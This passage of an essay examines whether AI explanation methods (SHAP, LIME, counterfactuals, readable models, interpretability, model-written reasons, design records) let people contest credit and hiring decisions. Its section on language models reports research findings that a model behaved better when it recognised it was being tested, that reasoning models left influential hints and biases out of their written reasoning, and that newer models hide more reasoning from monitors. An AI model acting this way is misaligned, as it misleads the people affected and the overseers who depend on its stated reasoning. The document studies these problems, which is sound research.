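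Suppose one notice cites only the short history and another cites only the late payments. Removing the short history lowers the score by 4, while removing the late payments lowers it by 3, so the first notice does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the short history loses all 9.5 points, while keeping only the late payments loses 6.5, so the second notice does better on sufficiency. This doesn't mean either test is defective, because comprehensiveness measures whether the refusal depended on the factor, and sufficiency measures whether the factor was enough to produce it.

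Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough, because this means its claim about the model must be correct but doesn't specify what it should claim. That has to be chosen to suit the explanation's purpose. They test this idea on a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing credit notices. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, computes Shapley values against an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest contributions.

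They argue that the reference should be close to the approval line, as in the Regulation B commentary's comparison with people who only just passed. Their reason is that the notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her. This is sensible, but it does not settle which reason comes first. The last two people in the table above both score exactly 1, yet comparing the applicant with each of them gives a different main reason.

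Joint effects cause another problem. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 points equally between the short history and the heavy credit use. A notice with room for two reasons would then name the late payments and the credit checks, but correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named one. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

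### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to choose explanation methods by calculation. They collected 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and concentrated on those that at least ten surveys cited. A legal expert among them worked out which properties various provisions of the AI Act require. For Article 86, on explaining individual decisions, these are faithfulness, stability, brevity and, to some extent, resistance to manipulation.

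The researchers then rated ten methods on each property from 1 to 5. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. To get a score for Article 86, they averaged the ratings within each of three categories, giving resistance to manipulation half weight, and then averaged the categories. SHAP, for example, has two ratings of 5 for faithfulness, two of 4 for robustness and one of 3 for brevity. Divided by 5, these give 1, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.8. Their ratings and formula give these results for four of the methods:

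| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first overall for the rules on technical documentation and for those on instructions and human oversight. Sovrano and colleagues call LIME "easily manipulated" and extremely sensitive to sampling. They warn that the ratings only compare these ten methods with one another and that a high score does not prove compliance.

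The ranking is less certain than its precise scores imply. The order held when the researchers shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this did not test the ratings themselves. SHAP's top ratings for faithfulness apply to exact calculations, and the toy network shows that even these can produce four different explanations of one refusal. If the two ratings of 5 were lowered to 3 for that reason, SHAP would score 0.67 and fall just behind Anchors. Its rating of 4 for resisting manipulation also looks too high, because Slack's group fooled both SHAP and LIME.

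Averaging also hides weaknesses. Anchors has the lowest possible rating for stability but comes second because its explanations are short. A court would probably care more that the stated reasons could change each time the bank ran the program.

Legal scholars have been more cautious about saying which method is best. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanations from European law. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented legal experts with explanations from current methods and asked for the experts' reasoning. Their views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

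### Finding faults and telling people what to change

Even severe critics of these methods accept that they help developers. Górski objects mainly to giving these explanations to consumers, and wants banks to offer customers justifiable AI instead. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call explaining black boxes to users paradoxical but consider the tools useful for debugging.

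Their paradox is that a simpler second model which matched the first completely would make the first unnecessary. The second model must therefore differ from the first, and its explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument holds for a simple model meant to explain all of a network's decisions, but not for an explanation of one decision. LIME's formula for the refused applicant could not replace the bank's network, because it would give her a score of 3.5 after five years at the address, when the network gives 0.5. But the formula matches the network exactly for inputs close to hers, so it explains her refusal faithfully.

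Afroogh and colleagues prefer expert verification of a system's outputs to explanations of them. That is good advice when people can check the outputs, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a fault that accuracy alone would have hidden. A model made of 500 decision trees sorted online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 92.4 per cent accuracy on test data. LIME, which removes words from a message and measures how the prediction changes, showed that the model relied on quirks of that dataset, so it would have failed on messages from elsewhere. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe a similar case, in which an image model distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

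Developers can use imperfect explanations in this way because they can test them. If LIME highlights the snow, they can show the model a wolf on grass. A developer who follows a false lead loses some time, but an applicant who does so may use her only appeal to contest a factor that hardly affected the decision.

Explanations of many decisions can also help a regulator. If an auditor computes Shapley values for 1,000 of the bank's refused applicants, she can compare how many points recent immigrants and other applicants lost because of the address term. Bauer and colleagues expect banking supervisors to use such patterns to look for signs of discrimination. The results would show the regulator which rule to ask about, though they would not prove that the rule is unlawful.

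The strongest argument for these methods is that they can give the individual customer practical advice. A letter that defends the refusal with provisions and arguments may not mention that she could get the loan next year by staying put and paying off 5,000 euros. Bauer and colleagues read the Dun & Bradstreet ruling as favouring such explanations. The advice is reliable only while the bank keeps the same network and threshold, so it would be more useful if the bank promised to honour it for a set time.

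### Changing a decision and overturning it

Advice on how to qualify for a loan next year assumes that this year's refusal was right. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call such help *recourse* in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The applicant accepts that she was a bad risk and asks how to become someone who gets the loan and repays it. They use *contestability* for the opposite case, in which she maintains that she would have repaid the loan and looks for evidence to have the refusal overturned.

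In defining a wrong decision, they distinguish what is true of an applicant from what the bank could have known about her. Let y be 1 if the applicant would in fact repay and 0 if she wouldn't. A decision is *normatively correct* if the bank lends when y = 1 and refuses when y = 0. "Normatively" refers to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, not to law or morality.

The bank cannot observe y in advance, so it must accept some risk of error. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with data x repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the bank will accept. The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend if p(x) is greater than τ and to refuse otherwise. If τ is 80 per cent and 90 per cent of people with the applicant's data repay, refusing her is epistemically wrong even if she would have defaulted. If only 60 per cent repay, refusing her is epistemically correct even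 if she would have repaid.

In practice the bank doesn't know p, and it doesn't always know x. It uses a model to estimate the probability from the data in its files, and it lends if the estimate exceeds τ. A refusal is *epistemically contestable* if the bank would have lent had it known the true probability and the true data. It is *normatively contestable* if the applicant would in fact have repaid.

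### An error somewhere nearby

An explanation alone cannot show that a prediction is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues build on a suggestion by Selbst and Barocas that people can compare explanations with their intuitions. A LIME weight can conflict with the expectation that a higher income should not hurt an applicant. A counterfactual can conflict with the expectation that nearly identical people should get the same decision. Anchors, which finds a short rule under which the model's decision almost never changes for similar cases, can produce a rule that conflicts with a belief that certain facts are enough to justify a loan.

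A decision tree trained on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit files refused an applicant when she asked for 1,344 but accepted her at 1,382. LIME gave the amount requested a positive weight, consistent with this result. Asking for more money should not make a loan easier to get, and a difference of 38 should hardly matter, so the model made a mistake, but it may have been the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344. The tree was meant as an example of a badly fitted model. It was right in 68 per cent of test cases, while lending to everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.

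In general, if two very similar people deserve the same decision but get different ones, at least one decision is wrong, and the counterfactual does not show which. Suppose a bank should lend to people whose true probability of repaying is above 0.5, but its faulty model lends to everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets a loan. Both should be refused, so the inconsistency comes from the mistaken loan.

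A clash with LIME's explanation is even weaker evidence that a decision is wrong. In the same example, the model's estimate rises to 1 at the midpoint and then falls, although the true probability keeps rising. For someone at 0.6, LIME correctly reports a downward slope, which shows that the model's probabilities are wrong. Yet the model rightly lends to this person and to everyone within 0.1 of them. The mathematical result also holds only if LIME's line fits the model closely enough, which an applicant would have to check first.

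Their treatment of Anchors is less convincing. In their counterexample, the rule that conflicts with the model applies to some of the person's neighbours but not to the person. If an applicant does meet a condition that is truly sufficient for a loan, refusing her is epistemically wrong by their own definition. But the condition and the refusal are enough to prove this, so the anchor adds little and their wider claim about the limits of explanations still holds.

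However, the claim covers only mistaken predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical grounds for contesting a decision, including discrimination, which they say others have studied widely. An explanation showing that the applicant was penalized for her age can still help her lawyer, who would then not need to show that the bank misjudged the risk.

### Evidence that can overturn a prediction

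Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. The first is predictive multiplicity, where several equally accurate models produce different decisions about the same person.

The second is wrong data. Suppose the applicant's 15,000 euros of debt is a loan she has repaid but the lender forgot to delete. With no debt her score is 1, and the bank should have lent to her. To find out whether a correction would change the decision, she needs to see the data on file and try a limited number of other values in the model, which the researchers call what-if access. Their argument assumes the model is right, but the bank can hardly dispute this without casting doubt on its own decisions.

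The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts for which the model has no input. A professor who suspects a student of cheating would look at earlier drafts of the essay if the student produced them, and a bank should likewise consider a letter showing that the applicant moved for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, the best possible predictions from more information lead to no more wrong decisions than the best possible predictions from less. An extra fact can still mislead the bank in a particular case, and no evidence could prevent some mistakes, such as refusing an applicant who will repay only because she is going to win the lottery.

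An applicant who offers overruling evidence must make the case herself. The bank has no model that includes the letter, so she must persuade an employee that it changes her chances of repayment enough to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think banks should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the person.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read as already giving people rights to all this evidence. The right to express a point of view would cover new facts, and a broad right to an explanation would cover what-if access and information about rival models. For the latter they also rely on the non-binding recital 71, which calls on controllers to minimise the risk of errors. This reading goes further than the CJEU has. The court suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation, while they say that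 counterfactuals alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply. But their point about purpose is hard to dismiss, because the court itself based the right to an explanation on the right to contest the decision.

They admit that their proposals could be expensive and could expose trade secrets, but argue that if a company cannot support a challenge, perhaps it should not automate the decision. They also assume that the bank wants to find its mistakes. A bank that loses 10,000 euros on a defaulter and earns 1,000 on a good customer has little to gain from reopening refusals, so applicants would probably need a court or a data protection authority to order the bank to give them access.

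## Readable models, internal analysis and written reasons

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals probe the bank's network from outside without changing it. The bank could instead replace the network with a model that people can read, have engineers examine what happens inside the existing network, or let a language model write the reasons for each decision.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

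A readable model is simple enough for a trained person to follow directly. The technical literature calls such models interpretable. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations whose decisions deeply affect people's lives should use readable models rather than black boxes with explanations attached.

She argues that no explanation can be completely faithful, which is the paradox that Afroogh and colleagues later took up. This argument, too, fails for explanations of a single decision.

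Rudin's practical arguments are stronger. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still name the wrong inputs. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores, included race in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her objection doesn't refute ProPublica's other finding, that COMPAS overestimated black defendants' risk more often, which concerns the program's results, not its inputs. A black box also makes it hard to take account of facts it leaves out. COMPAS scores don't reflect how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

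Models that need more facts are also more exposed to typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant. If staff enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. For a model that needs only three facts, the figure would be 3 per cent.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is short enough to print in full:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
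2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS learned this list from the Florida records. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule gets into the list only if it reduces the errors by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data the program found the best possible list in under a minute, and the list made both kinds of mistake about as often as COMPAS did.

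The comparison weakens the case for selling a secret formula, but it tells us little about deep networks, because COMPAS was not built with machine learning. Rudin herself concludes from its documentation that people could read the model if the company published it.

The list also shows why readability is useful. A 19-year-old man with a clean record can see that the program predicts his arrest because he is young and male. For a 20-year-old woman with three earlier offences, the program predicts no arrest, but it will predict one once she turns 21. A defence lawyer can find these oddities without an expert and start arguing at once about whether a court may rely on them, though the list doesn't settle that question.

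Rudin suggests a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate a readable model would have been. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on the organisation using the black box and predicts that few could meet it. Whether that prediction is right depends on how much accuracy an organisation loses by using a readable model.

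### Adding up one curve per input

A list of three rules is too crude for most lenders. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a more flexible readable model. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation at Microsoft, and Amsterdam chose an EBM to screen welfare applications. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives the basic formula, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

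g(p) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Each f is a curve that turns one input into points, and the model adds up the points and a constant, β0. The function g converts a probability to the same scale as this total, so a total of 0 means 50 per cent, 1 means 73 per cent and 2 means 88 per cent. Because each curve depends on a single input, the bank can print it as a graph.

*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes how training builds the curves. The program fits a very small decision tree that uses only the first input, then one that uses only the second to correct the remaining error, and so on, cycling through the inputs many times. It then adds together all the trees for each input to produce that input's curve. The program can also add a few terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as coloured grids.

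The bank's ten-number network happens to have this form. Its score is a pair term for income and debt, max(0, a − b − 1), plus a curve for years at the address, −max(0, 2 − c). The refused applicant gets 0.5 from the first and −1 from the second. These numbers are part of the calculation itself, so no separate method has to estimate them. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs' explanations of single predictions as exact in this sense. A network with 2,000 hidden units can't normally be separated into terms like these, because its units mix all the inputs.

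Two choices still remain. The bank could raise the whole address curve by one point and lower the constant by one point without changing any score, so somebody has to choose where the curve's zero lies. A lender writing an American refusal notice would also have to decide how to divide the pair term between income and debt.

An EBM with 100 inputs has at least 100 curves, too many for anyone to keep in mind. But a lawyer can have the bank list her client's points for each input, then look up the curves for the few that counted most against the client. If the address curve dips strangely at three years, she can ask why.

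### What readability costs in accuracy

Lenders have long used readable models such as logistic regression, which weighs inputs in a single sum. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) says that this method had become the industry standard by the 1990s and still is in regulated retail lending. The paper also cites a 2015 benchmark in which methods that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5, and a point is 0.01.

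EBMs seem to close most of that gap. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared them with LightGBM, a strong method that combines many decision trees, on 24 real datasets. The EBM had an average AUC of 0.9080 and LightGBM 0.9094. In a heart disease test in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the EBM reached 0.8430 and the best rival 0.8440. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), which used data from the lender Lending Club, readable models with ten inputs performed comparably to a black box with almost nine times as many.

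They look much worse in league tables. In *TabArena* (2025), a running benchmark for tables of data, the best version of the EBM had a rating of 1292 and the leading neural network 1569. The ratings work as in chess, where a gap of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so the network would be expected to win about five comparisons in six. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods and versions of methods on 38 datasets, and the best EBM had an average rank of 65. The winning method on each dataset had, on average, 16.4 per cent less error than that EBM.

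These results are compatible, because a ranking shows the order of the methods but not the size of the differences between them. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, reducing its error of 0.10 by 16.4 per cent gives an AUC of about 0.916. The comparison also favours the EBM's competitors, because it picks the best method for each dataset after the results are known. In the 2025 table, even the leading network still had room for improvement, at 6.4 per cent on average.

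The strongest alternatives to readable models are now tabular foundation models. Developers train these models in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A bank then enters its past cases along with the new applicant's data, and the model makes a prediction without further training. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of credit data and found these models the most accurate on average, especially where there were few past cases or few defaults. A small lender with a new product might therefore lose a meaningful amount of accuracy by insisting on a readable model.

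Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to get both. They changed the last step of such a model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and the modified models did as well as the originals on 55 datasets. The bank could then tell the applicant which earlier borrowers counted most against her. But an opaque network still determines which borrowers resemble her, which is what she would want to dispute.

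On ordinary tabular data, then, a readable model often scores only a fraction of an AUC point lower than a black box, and sometimes one or two points lower. Rudin argues that comparing models on fixed data misses a benefit of readability. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent, while reading the models' results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. A bank that defends a black box on grounds of accuracy should at least have measured the difference on its own applicants.

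None of this applies to text and images. Rudin limits her claim about equal accuracy to data with meaningful inputs, and Baesens and colleagues call deep learning the uncontested leader for language and pictures. A curve for a single pixel would be useless. Rudin thinks some readability is possible even there, for instance in models that compare a new case with known ones. A bank can also limit where it uses an opaque model. For example, a network could read the income off a scanned payslip, the applicant could check the figure, and an EBM could do the scoring.

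### Looking inside the network

If the bank keeps a large network, an engineer can record its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer computes from its input. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers found that combinations of neurons stand for concepts, after first hoping that each neuron would stand for one. For example, neurons 1 and 2 together might stand for "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 for "chair". A combination that stands for a concept is called a feature.

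The simplest way to find a feature is a linear probe. For example, a researcher runs many texts about cats through the model and averages the activations, which gives a direction in the space of all possible activations. She can then measure how far a new text's activations point in that direction. Other methods train a second network to find large numbers of features automatically, which people or programs then label.

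An active feature may not affect the output, so researchers need to change it and run the model again to find out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reports such a test on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. This is better evidence than any label because it shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

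The same paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The method traces the steps in a more readable stand-in for the model, with correction terms for whatever the stand-in misses, so there is still a question of whether those steps match the model's own.

Later work has been useful in narrower ways. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praises Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal features involved in that recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models screen job applications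 that differed only in signs of race and gender. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of black and female candidates. Where they could edit a model's internals, they neutralised the directions representing race and gender, which usually reduced the gap to below 1 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how legible the insides of large models are. Earlier work held that most units in ordinary networks do many unrelated jobs. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now argues that researchers misread the evidence. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, collects reactions that range from "a major moment in scientific history" to indifference from specialists. He places himself in the middle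 and doubts that the field is close to solved. Even if Cammarata is right, the applicant could not learn from each neuron's job how thousands of them combined in her case.

The laboratories have lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work, but now prioritises research that can help with safety within months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal and finding the causes of incidents.

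An incident investigation is close to what a litigator wants, because it starts from one act and looks for its cause. But Anthropic's investigators have access to the weights, the logs and the people who built the tools, and they work for the company whose model misbehaved.

An outside expert would have a hard time in court. Suppose the bank uses a language model to read applications, and she testifies that a feature for "recent immigrant" was active when it refused the applicant. The bank's lawyer will ask how she knows what the feature means. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text and sometimes to unrelated text. Different teams mapping the same model also got different results. The tools are still changing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading out concepts from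 a model's middle layers mainly by discarding noisy data, and asked readers to treat the work like remarks at a lab meeting. American federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider whether a method has a known error rate and general acceptance among specialists, and this one has neither.

The expert could suppress the feature. If the refusal then turned into an approval, that would be evidence that the feature influenced the decision, provided the change disturbed nothing else. Often she can get similar evidence with less work by editing the application and running the model again. Internal analysis is more useful when the model infers someone's origin from many small clues across the file, because there is no single fact to edit.

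### Reasons written by a language model

Unlike an EBM or a map of features, a language model can also write a page of prose that applies rules to facts. Lawyers are used to judging such prose, which makes it more persuasive than a list of points.

A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, piece by piece, using what it learned in training about which pieces fit what came before. If someone asks why it refused a loan, it produces the sort of reasons that usually accompany a refusal. This process doesn't require the reasons to be based on the calculation behind the decision. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a simple example. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one route that estimated the size of the answer and another that found the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

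Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text can influence the result, but it may not include everything that mattered. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

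In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues looked for contradictions without planting anything. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each. This systematic pattern appeared in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

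The same Claude model looks nearly perfect in one study and poor in the other because the studies count different things. Arcuschin's group counted all the question pairs, most of which gave the models no reason to go wrong. Chen's group counted only cases in which an outside influence had changed the answer, and checked whether the text disclosed it. Chen's measure is closer to what a court hearing a discrimination claim needs to know, which is whether the reasons would reveal an improper influence if there was one. But quiz questions differ greatly from loan files, and a model that leaves out a hint may have described its other considerations correctly.

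Some evidence suggests that the problem is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. A model with this ability can leave more of its reasoning out of the reasons it writes. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

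### A biased decision with impeccable reasons

The company using the model can reply that judges also write their reasons after deciding, and that an appeal court reviews those reasons, not the judge's thought process. On this argument, a decision should stand if the stated reasons are true, lawful and sufficient, regardless of what produced it.

Some decisions can be judged correct without knowing how the software reached them. If a benefit is open only to people earning less than a fixed amount, and the claimant earns more, refusal is the only possible outcome. The court can confirm this by checking the income and the limit, even if the software used an absurd method.

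In hiring, a written reason can be accurate and still omit what decided the outcome. Suppose two applicants have the same qualifications and neither has led a team, which the advertisement lists as desirable experience. The model rejects one and generates a letter giving her lack of that experience as the reason. It invites the other to an interview and generates a letter praising his technical record. Both letters are accurate, both criteria are lawful, and a court that read only her letter would find nothing wrong with it. But if the two applications differ only in the applicant's name, the name decided who got the interview.

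Karvonen and Marks found that the models they tested could infer race or gender from something as slight as the college a candidate had attended. The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning, so a reviewer checking the letters one at a time could have approved them all.

A prejudiced manager can also hide behind good reasons, so the comparison with people is partly fair. But it supports reviewing the software more closely, because an expert can change the name and rerun a model, which she can't do with a manager. Language models often give varying answers to the same input, so she should run each version many times. If the model invites the man in 70 of 100 runs and the woman in 50 of 100, the quality of the letters no longer matters much.

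Stated reasons are still useful. If a company rejected a candidate for never having led a team, it can be asked how many others it invited to interview despite the same gap. Checking the answer requires access to other candidates' files, which a single rejection letter doesn't provide. Where the law leaves the decision-maker a choice, reviewing the stated reasons alone is not enough.

### Explanations built as legal arguments

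Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, propose a form of written reasons that is easier to attack. They start from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into six parts. The refused applicant's case would look like this:

| Part | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bank should refuse the loan |
| Qualifier (how sure the claim is) | Probably |
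| Premises (the facts) | She has lived at her address for one year |
| Warrant (the step from facts to claim) | People who moved recently default more often |
| Backing (the general rule behind that step) | Lending rules that allow the bank to consider an address |
| Rebuttal (possible exceptions) | Unless she moved for a better-paid job |

A score of −0.5 contains none of this. Set out in parts, the refusal gives her lawyer several separate points to attack.

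The next step is to draw the whole dispute as a graph, with arrows showing which arguments attack which. An argument stands only if every argument attacking it fails. In one example, a driver has hit a pedestrian who crossed on a red light. The driver says the pedestrian ran out unpredictably, and the other side answers that the driver had time to stop. He replies that he reacted as well as he could, and they say he was distracted. They add that he was speeding and that the pedestrian was a child.

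Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the pedestrian wins because that side has the larger set of arguments, five against four, but courts don't decide cases by counting arguments, and neither does the theory the paper uses. The theory looks for sets of arguments that can answer every attack and can't be enlarged, and the paper's graph has two of them. In one, the driver was distracted and so was at fault, while in the other he reacted as well as he could and neither side's main claim is accepted. The graph is more useful to a lawyer than a verdict, because it leaves the case open and shows that it depends on one question of fact, which witnesses might settle.

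A more elaborate version ranks the values behind the arguments. In one example, the authors rank customer protection highest, so a customer who sues his bank over an unauthorised payment wins. They point out that the ranking shows both sides in advance which way the court leans. Whoever writes the ranking also largely decides the case.

The proposal's formal structure is stronger than the evidence for it. The authors worked out their example disputes by hand and left testing the graphs on judges or litigants to future research. They admit that turning cases into formal arguments takes a lot of effort. Their claim that people cannot challenge explanations based on rules or examples is also too strong, since a defendant can easily challenge Rudin's three rules.

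Whether such an explanation is faithful depends on how the decision is produced. If the decision is computed from the graph itself, the graph is a kind of readable model, and defeating an argument in it can change the result. If the bank's network produces the decision and other software draws the graph afterwards, the applicant can win every argument in the graph without changing the network's score of −0.5.

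## Explaining the design instead of the decision

If a lawyer cannot find out why the network gave her client a score of −0.5, she can still ask why the bank built a network that produces such scores. People chose what the network would predict, which past loans it would learn from and what score an applicant would need. They can explain those choices without referring to the network's weights.

Several scholars prefer this question. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

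1. Every trained system results from choices that people made.
2. Those people can record their choices and defend them in ordinary language.
3. The law can review how somebody made a rule as well as how somebody applied it.
4. Lawyers can therefore review what a trained system decided, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

The premises are largely sound, but the conclusion claims more than they support.

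### Looking for reasons among the designers

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He calls the complaint that software is inscrutable a "category error", because critics search the mechanism for reasons that only its designers and operators can have. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it fit for some purpose and should be able to say why. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to run learning software over its data without asking what the result should capture. He wants reviewers to ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered, why they rejected them, and whether a harmful result would have followed from any design or only from the chosen one.

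That last question helps us understand COMPAS, the risk program used in Eric Loomis's case. ProPublica found a racial gap in the program's errors. Kroll traces the gap to the combination of the two groups' different arrest rates and a design requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everybody, rather than to a hidden flaw in the formula.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose police later re-arrest 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A and 250 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the program rates 60 per cent of the people who are later re-arrested as high risk, and 60 per cent of its high ratings are right. In group A, it rates 500 people as high risk and is wrong about 200, or 40 per cent of those who are not re-arrested. In group B, it rates 250 as high risk and is wrong about 100, or 13 per cent of those who are not re-arrested. To make these error rates equal,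 the developers would have to let high ratings be right more often in one group than in the other, or miss more of the future arrests in group A. A lawyer can argue about that choice without seeing the program's formula.

Lehr and Ohm call the seven steps before a system goes into use "playing with the data" and the finished product "the running model". They suggest checking the subjects of sentences in articles about machine learning. If every subject is a system or an algorithm, and never a programmer or statistician, the author has probably overlooked the work people do. They also reject the industry's saying that machine learning is more art than science, because analysts can describe each step quite well.

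They argue for looking at the earlier steps mainly because of timing. While people are still building a system, a rule can require a readable model or forbid a certain kind of network. Once the system is running, they write, "all we can do is rue the choice".

### Whether anyone kept a record

Kroll argues that information about design decisions is always available but generally doesn't reach the people who need it for a review. He adds that poorly documented development is "remarkably common", even for software that significantly affects people. It is therefore safer to assume that designers can record their choices than that they did.

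Aircraft engineers start from properties that must always hold, for example that the control surfaces respond whenever the pilot moves a control. Developers of safety-critical software present it with an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the software works as intended. Many commercial teams instead release a rough version quickly and keep improving it. Kroll thinks this leaves fewer occasions for review, and little time for features that matter to only a small share of users. In the bank's case, recent movers could be such a group.

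Secrecy is another obstacle, though Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman think people overrate it. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they conclude that the public needs records of what the government wanted from an algorithm, how it put the algorithm into practice and how it checked the results, but will not usually need the secret code. Contractors must also tell the agency enough about how they developed the product. An agency that never asked for this information when it bought the software will not have it to disclose.

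The timing of the record also matters. A design file that the bank assembles after a complaint has the same weakness as a letter written after a refusal, because it may contain good reasons that nobody had at the time. Lehr and Ohm suggest record-keeping requirements and even keystroke loggers for the development stage. They would consider requiring analysts to record, for example, whether they treated one kind of error as worse than another.

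### Reviewing how someone made the rule

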